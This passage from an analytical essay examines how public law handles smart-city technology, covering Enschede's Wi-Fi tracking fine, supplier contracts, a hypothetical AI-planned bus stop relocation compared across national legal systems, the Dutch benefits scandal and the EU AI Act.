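The Wi-Fi counters that Enschede decided to install in 2017 fit that description. Computable explains that boxes in the shopping streets picked up signals from passing phones and gave each phone a unique code. Counting the codes around a box at one moment shows how busy the street is, but keeping them for longer can show where a particular phone goes. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the city's executive €600,000 in its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021).

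The Overijssel District Court ruled in early 2024 that the authority had been wrong to do so. The system shortened the phones' hardware addresses, but the authority had described ways someone might still identify the phones' owners. According to BarentsKrans' *Data & Privacy Update* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, the court held that a theoretical possibility was not enough and that the authority should have investigated whether anyone could reasonably be expected to use those methods.

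Computable reports that the sensors' supplier, PFM Intelligence Group, took the judgment as confirmation that its product meets strict privacy standards. As BarentsKrans describes the reasoning, the court found only that the regulator had not proved its case. The judgment is still awkward for Ranchordás, who writes that data "can be easily re-identified", because on this court's approach a regulator needs evidence about the particular system. For Arnhem's 9999 records, for example, the regulator would have to find out how many homes share a container and whether some other record, such as camera footage, shows who was standing there at the time.

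Ranchordás warns that personalised nudges may rest on stereotypes, and that cities will nudge supposed "misbehavers" harder than others. Arnhem's plan to find neighbourhoods in need of waste education could have that effect without identifying anyone. If the containers in a poor district are too small or too far away, its residents may look careless in the data. Data protection law barely covers neighbourhood totals, so residents would need equality law or the principles of good administration to challenge the city's conclusion.

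### Companies between the city and its citizens

Ranchordás objects that companies supplying a city need to make a profit, while the city should pursue the public interest. Suppliers may find residents' data useful for advertising or for calculating credit risk. Officials often know too little about the technology to notice when these aims conflict, so in her view the firm that designs a nudge can shape it to serve its own interests. She also cites a report by the campaign group Privacy International on a study that tracked London Underground passengers by Wi-Fi, apparently with plans to extend the tracking and sell the data.

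Her extreme example is Gurgaon, an Indian city that private companies built almost entirely. The city was developing apps for citizens and sensors for its rubbish lorries while, according to Ranchordás, it had no basic infrastructure such as sewerage or electricity. She presumably means public networks serving everyone, since the city is also full of luxurious offices and she says former villagers have *limited* access to power and clean water.

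Gurgaon shows what can happen when investors decide whom a city serves. It is weaker evidence about the effects of city technology, because villagers there would lack clean water with or without the sensors. Ranchordás concedes that most smart cities are far less privatized. Their usual problem is that a city with little bargaining power has signed a contract with a powerful supplier.

Voorwinden explains that if the supplier in such a contract uses closed data formats or secret code, the city cannot check how the system reaches its results or easily leave the supplier. According to European Commission figures from 2013, 40% of public authorities found it too costly to change their IT systems because they would have to replace many others too. A quarter feared that they could not transfer their information.

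Partnerships also make it less clear who is responsible under the GDPR. When a city and a company decide together what to do with data, both are responsible and must agree who answers residents' requests. If the company alone decides, it may be able to rely on its own "legitimate interests", a legal basis that public authorities cannot use for their tasks. Voorwinden points out that involving a company may weaken democratic oversight, because the city would probably have needed legislation for the same processing. A private operator in Arnhem might therefore try to justify keeping bin data that the city could not keep, although residents' interests could still outweigh the company's.

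Voorwinden is more hopeful about partnerships than Ranchordás. Studies of Dutch prisons found that private involvement could improve transparency and quality when the contract included clear specifications and monitoring. Voorwinden therefore takes up the American scholar Jody Freeman's idea of "publicisation", extending the requirements of public law to companies that do public work. A city might require outside audits, open data formats, and access to source code and error rates. Amsterdam, for instance, hired the accountancy firm KPMG to examine algorithms that the city and its commercial partners used.

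The drawback is that cities must know what to ask for and may have to pay for it. Voorwinden adds that many smart city projects are short experiments with deliberately vague agreements, which makes it hard to set targets in advance.

### Bargaining with platforms

*The New City Regulators*, which Ranchordás wrote with Catalina Goanta, extends the problem to digital platforms, whose values may clash with local ones. Ranchordás and Goanta recognise that platforms also create value, and favour co-regulation, in which public authorities and companies share the work of regulating. As remedies, they propose "local public-interest technology", as a new way of creating knowledge and services, and a system of negotiated contracts that balances platform values with public ones.

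The contracts are a response to the platforms' "functional sovereignty". Media Evolution's *The City as a License* traces the term to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who warns of a shift away from governments that make rules for a territory. For example, a platform for holiday lets may have more information about a city's rented rooms than the city does, and can remove a landlord faster than an inspector could. The city then needs the platform's help to enforce its own housing rules.

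Negotiation works better with a supplier of bins than with a letting platform. Before it buys, a city can insist that card readers delete the chip code, and choose another firm if the supplier refuses. A letting platform sells the city nothing, so the city has to bargain by offering permits or access to public space, or by threatening stricter rules. Small cities may have little to offer or threaten, and would do better to negotiate together.

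Public-interest technology could strengthen a city's position if it means the city, perhaps with a university, can build or at least understand the systems it depends on. Ranchordás had already called in 2018 for local governments to regain control of their digital services and improve their officials' digital skills. For the bin card, someone at the city only needs to know that the card reader can open a container without recording who used it, and to require this in the contract.

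## A bus stop moved by an algorithm: can public law control a predictive city?

A city can write rules for a card reader into a contract because it knows what the device should do. This is harder when the city buys software that predicts people's behavior and plans accordingly, because it may have nobody who can explain the result. Ranchordás argues that public law is poorly equipped for such systems.

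### A law that reacts and systems that predict

Part of Ranchordás's argument in the abstract of her 2022 paper, *Smart Cities, Artificial Intelligence and Public Law*, is that city systems try to anticipate crime, congestion or pollution, while the principles and tools of public law mostly respond to what has already happened. An authority decides, a citizen objects and a court reviews the decision. If a city sends more police to a street because software predicts burglaries there, residents may notice the patrols without ever receiving a decision they could challenge.

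She also thinks that the law is designed to catch the wrong kind of mistake. It restrains discretion, an official's freedom to choose between lawful options, and guards against individual failings, such as carelessness in one case. But faulty software can repeat an error in every case, and software sorts people into categories that no statute mentions. Finally, she objects to the exclusion of residents who do not fit the city's idea of a smart citizen.

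Ranchordás had been working towards this since 2018, when she observed in a post on cities and corporations that administrative law still revolved around human discretion, and warned that cities deciding by "the rule of numbers" would ignore local customs. In their handbook chapter of that year, Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas and Klop discuss three legal problems, starting with the mismatch between administrative law and data-driven government, followed by outsourcing and the lack of transparency. Their 2024 edition keeps the same three.

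### Mrs Fritz and the 900 metres

A hypothetical case from the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, not from Ranchordás, offers a way to test the thesis. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) sets out the facts and compares the answers that legal scholars gave for ten countries and the EU.

The city of Wantaa wants to reorganise the bus routes in its centre. It holds a public consultation on an online platform, where Mrs Fritz, who has used the bus for years, asks the city to keep the stop near her home. The city feeds all the submissions into an AI program, along with its own material on routes, frequency and population. The program uses a large language model from an outside company, which keeps the code secret. The program produces a plan, and the competent body adopts it unchanged as "efficient, rational, and sustainable". Mrs Fritz then finds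 that her stop is 900 metres away.

In the facts of the case, the program is a black box because the company holds a patent on the code. This is confused, since an inventor has to disclose an invention to patent it, and most of the national reports sensibly discuss trade secrets instead. Even without secrecy, Mrs Fritz would learn little from the source code about why her stop moved, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. She would learn more from the instructions and material that the city gave the model.

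The case also tests some parts of the thesis better than others. Planning bus routes involves some prediction of demand, but it doesn't put anyone in Wantaa under suspicion for their predicted behavior.

| Country | Can she challenge the plan in court? | Can she see the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No | No |
| Germany | No, though she may be able to object during planning | No |
| China | No | Perhaps, if the public interest outweighs secrecy |
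| Estonia | Probably not | Yes |
| Spain | The report describes only a complaint to the council | Secrecy may prevent it |
| United States | Perhaps, because the city gave no proper reasons | Doubtful, but the city must disclose assumptions built into it |
| France | Yes | In theory, no |
| Italy | Apparently yes | Probably |
| Netherlands | Yes | Possibly only the judge can |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Uncertain |

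### Who gets into court

Austria's law on bus lines gives passengers no rights of their own, so Zußner (2026) concludes in *A Contested Bus Stop Relocation* that Mrs Fritz has no remedy. She can ask the city for its reasons and will probably get an answer, but she cannot do much with it. German courts would turn her away because the state's duty to provide public transport serves the public at large and gives no individual passenger a claim. Chinese courts review only decisions about particular cases, and a change of bus routes counts as a general measure, so they could not hear her case even if the city had unlawfully skipped the consultation.

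Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, who wrote the Estonian report, finds it hard to see how someone could sue merely for disliking where a bus stop is. She thinks political pressure on the local authority is a more likely remedy. Her suggestion has some merit, because a council can put a stop back, which a court would rarely do. But pressure works best for people with time and allies, and an individual passenger may have neither.

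These answers fit Ranchordás's criticism that the law has trouble with systems that rearrange a whole city at once. Yet Mrs Fritz would have fared no better in any of the four countries if a human planner had moved the stop without an algorithm. The obstacle is that the plan applies to everyone, and courts were turning away complaints about such plans long before cities had AI.

Ranchordás might agree. According to Leiden University's summary of her January 2026 lecture on Swedish regions, she traced the disappearance of citizens from AI policy to older causes, including public-sector management reforms and the politics of welfare fraud.

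### How a black box can help the citizen

The table shows that publishing a secret algorithm may not be enough to give the people it affects a legal remedy. In Estonia, according to Nyman-Metcalf, anyone with a digital ID can read the source code, though she does not explain how this would work for a private company's secret program. Mrs Fritz would probably still have no case there, whereas in the Netherlands she would probably win, even though she might never see the code.

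Dutch law treats the relocation of a bus stop as a traffic order, which Mrs Fritz can appeal. Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink explain that the city has wide discretion over such orders and does not have to prove that this one was necessary, but it must show which traffic interests it served and how it weighed them against the others. It cannot do this if it cannot explain its own program. The program's opacity also shifts the burden of proof, so Mrs Fritz need not prove the plan irrational. The city must instead show which data the program used and how those data rationally lead to the decision.

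Gordon Anthony thinks she may have strong grounds in the United Kingdom. A public body that consults people must conscientiously consider what they say, and Wantaa's officials can hardly have done so if they don't know how the program processed the comments. Accepting the plan without question may also have broken the rule against fettering discretion, which forbids an authority to give up its power to judge each case.

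Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU report, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He takes the words "efficient, rational, and sustainable", though brief and generic, as evidence that a person assessed the plan. He also doubts that a change of "only 900 metres" is disproportionate. Parona is right that adopting a plan unchanged does not prove that nobody checked it, since a careful planner may find nothing to change. But three adjectives are weak evidence that anyone checked. The city could settle the matter with a note of what its planners examined and which alternatives they rejected.

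This part of the comparison counts against Ranchordás, who presents the law's preoccupation with human discretion as a weakness. Here, that preoccupation gives Mrs Fritz her best arguments, because someone at the city had the power to choose and the law allows scrutiny of how that person used it. Della Cananea accordingly concludes that general principles such as transparency and the duty to give reasons still govern administrations that use AI. His conclusion is sound but limited, since a duty to give reasons does little for someone whom no court will hear.

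### An error in every district

Suppose Mrs Fritz wins because the city gave no proper reasons. Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman point out that an American city could probably reissue the plan using the correct procedure, and the stop would stay where it is.

Suppose also that the program, without anyone intending it, favours districts whose residents send in many comments. It would take stops away from districts where fewer people use the platform, and each passenger would notice only the loss of her own stop. A court hearing Mrs Fritz's appeal would look at her street and might never discover the pattern. This is the kind of systemic error that Ranchordás has in mind, and the case supports her on this point.

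The national reports contain some tools for finding such a pattern that don't depend on a passenger going to court. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, writing on Germany, suggest that the city ask the company for several plans, each with different weights for costs or a different maximum walking distance. Officials would see the trade-offs and could choose between the plans without reading the code. Italy's Council of State held in 2019 that an administration using software that evolves by itself must test it frequently and correct it where necessary.

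Public law also sometimes applies before any harm occurs. In a formal German planning procedure, the authority must announce its plan before it is final, and people can object, though it is unclear whether a bus network needs that procedure. Under British law, an authority that consults must do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage. Calling public law "reactive" is therefore too sweeping. The word fits better where a system acts continuously and never produces a plan that people can object to, as with daily police patrols.

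### Could a program be fairer than an official?

A year before the 2022 paper, Ranchordás took a more hopeful view. *Smart Public Law* (Iaione and Ranchordas, 2021) argues that automation could benefit public law by keeping friendships, animosities and personal interests out of decisions. According to a footnote, Ranchordás wrote the introduction, the part on automated decisions and the conclusion, and Christian Iaione wrote the parts on blockchain, so the argument in this form is hers.

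In 2021 she starts from the same observation as in 2022, that administrative law developed as a defence against human flaws such as nepotism and corruption, and notes that a machine might not have them. Her main example is public procurement, where officials have a lot of discretion over who wins a contract and corruption is a common worry. Automation also suits decisions that an authority must take quickly and in bulk under clear written rules, such as calculating tax returns.

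Her argument has some force when applied to Wantaa. A councillor would find it harder to keep a stop outside a friend's shop if a program compared all the stops by the same standard. But favouritism could enter earlier, when someone chooses the standard or the supplier, and it would then affect every route. She also argues only about what automation could do, and offers no measurements of corruption before and after its introduction.

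Ranchordás notes that a program that follows fixed rules can show which rule it applied, but a system that keeps learning from new data may have changed since it made last year's decision, in which case nobody can reconstruct that decision. Legal terms such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" also have no single correct meaning and change over time, while a program trained on past cases is tied to how the terms were applied in them. There is therefore no single correct answer to whether a 900-metre walk is reasonable for Mrs Fritz. She proposes independent commissions to supervise the development of algorithms and audit their use. This would address her later worry about systemic errors better than more litigation, because an auditor can examine all the bus stops together.

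### The invisible citizen

In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) turns from cities to government in general, using the Netherlands as her main example. She describes how citizens and the administration become invisible to each other. As counters close and forms move online, citizens no longer see the administration or know how to exercise their rights when dealing with it, while the administration sees data points instead of people.

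Her account of prediction is also more concrete than the one in the 2022 abstract. A system that assesses the risk of welfare fraud estimates how likely people of a certain kind are to cheat, not whether a particular person has cheated, and officials then watch the whole group more closely. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities treated thousands of people who had never intended to commit fraud as potential fraudsters. Mistakes and departures from the model of a "good citizen", such as an immigrant background, triggered the algorithms. The officials who were supposed to provide human judgment had neither the resources nor the instructions to do so, and the courts responded too late. The scandal is much stronger evidence for her thesis than the bus stop, because the prediction itself caused the harm.

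The chapter also explains who counts as a smart citizen. Digital services assume an average citizen who can read official language, use a computer and manage without help. Millions of people may not fit this description, and those who do can stop fitting it after a bereavement or a serious illness. Mrs Fritz is fairly smart by this standard, since she found the platform and submitted her comment. A neighbour who could not do so would be missing from the data. A healthy adult can walk 900 metres in about eleven minutes, but someone with a walking frame may have to give up the bus if the stop is that far away. Anthony assumes that Mrs Fritz is an older woman and suggests that British equality law may oblige the city to explain itself to her for that reason.

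Ranchordás rejects letting officials make more exceptions as a general solution, because large numbers of exceptions would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. She adds that all law, digital or not, applies to people through categories it creates, so no reform could make it account for everything about each person. In her view, tailor-made solutions should remain exceptional and proportionate.

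The city cannot move a stop for Mrs Fritz alone, because every passenger on the route would have a longer journey or a different walk. An exception would also favour her over a neighbour who did not know how to complain. If the plan is unfair to people who walk with difficulty, the city should change the maximum walking distance for everyone.

What she proposes instead is a mixture of measures:

- Authorities should assess the effects of digital systems on human rights and public values, including whether they shut out people who cannot use them. She thinks such assessments might be compulsory in many situations.
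- Citizens should have a right to human contact, by which she means diligent and meaningful dealings with the administration and not a personal service for every request.
- Officials should check an automated result against another program or a separate investigation.

The right to human contact is the least developed of these, as she admits when she calls it a "first appeal". In Wantaa it might mean talking to a planner who knows the route and has the authority to reopen the decision. Without that authority, the planner could only explain the decision to Mrs Fritz. Checking one program against another also has a weakness, because two programs trained on the same incomplete data may make the same mistake. A planner who walks the route with a few of its older passengers would be a better check.

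### Where the discretion goes

Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes human discretion among levels of government, professions and citizens, whereas Ranchordás sometimes writes as if automation replaced it. Officials have less to decide in routine work, but better information may give them more room for judgment in difficult cases.

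In Wantaa, discretion has moved from the route planner to whoever wrote the model's instructions and to the company that built the model. This is a useful correction to the 2022 thesis, because a law about human discretion still has something to control, provided it covers the purchase and design of the system as well as the final approval. Records may not be enough to find that discretion, however. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which the computer system recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used.

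Their remedy is "accountable discretion", which includes more freedom for officials, human-led decisions, sound data management and oversight by citizens. The paper is mainly conceptual, and its optimism depends on officials questioning the program's output. The Dutch benefits scandal shows how badly this can fail when officials have strict instructions and little time.

Hacker and Neyer (2023), in *Substantively smart cities*, place more trust in residents. They argue that participation and fundamental rights depend on each other. Residents notice problems that regulators lack the resources to find, but only law can compel a supplier to fix them. A single round of participation is not enough, as San Diego shows. The city installed smart street lights to gather environmental and traffic data, and in 2020 the authorities used them to track Black Lives Matter protesters. Residents who had approved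 of the lights for their original purpose would have had no say in this later use.

Hacker and Neyer's best examples are the online platforms of Barcelona and Madrid. Barcelona's platform let 32,000 people help to formulate the city's strategic plan, and Madrid's had more than 655,000 registered users by late 2019. These numbers measure how many people took part, not how often they changed a decision. Wantaa had a platform too. In a survey of 663 residents of Frankfurt (Oder), 46% expected a vote on important decisions and only 27% favoured consultation, which is all that Mrs Fritz got. Even a vote might not help her, so participation needs the support of equality law. Most voters live near some other stop, and an online vote would again miss the neighbour who stays offline.

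### What the AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act is the most obvious attempt to apply public law before harm occurs. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, mainly those for listed sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. A public authority that uses a listed system must follow the supplier's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it, and ensure that any input data the authority controls are relevant and representative. The authority must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or support decisions about them.

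For most of the listed uses, the authority must also register its use of the system and assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts. That comes close to the compulsory assessment Ranchordás wants. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

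Even then, they would not help Mrs Fritz. Parona concludes that the bus program is not high-risk, and that the right to an explanation would not apply anyway because the plan is not a decision about an individual. At most, the act's separate transparency rules might require Wantaa to label model-written text about the plan if no human has reviewed it.

Ranchordás's own examples of prediction would also largely escape the act's requirements. Software that forecasts congestion is high-risk only if it is a safety component in managing road traffic, and even then the authority need not assess its effects on fundamental rights. Software that forecasts air pollution would not normally be on the high-risk list. The act regulates predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and bans some of them, but it generally does not regulate programs that predict which streets will have burglaries.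 For systems that act on places and crowds, residents will still depend mainly on national administrative law, which varies in the ways Mrs Fritz's case shows.
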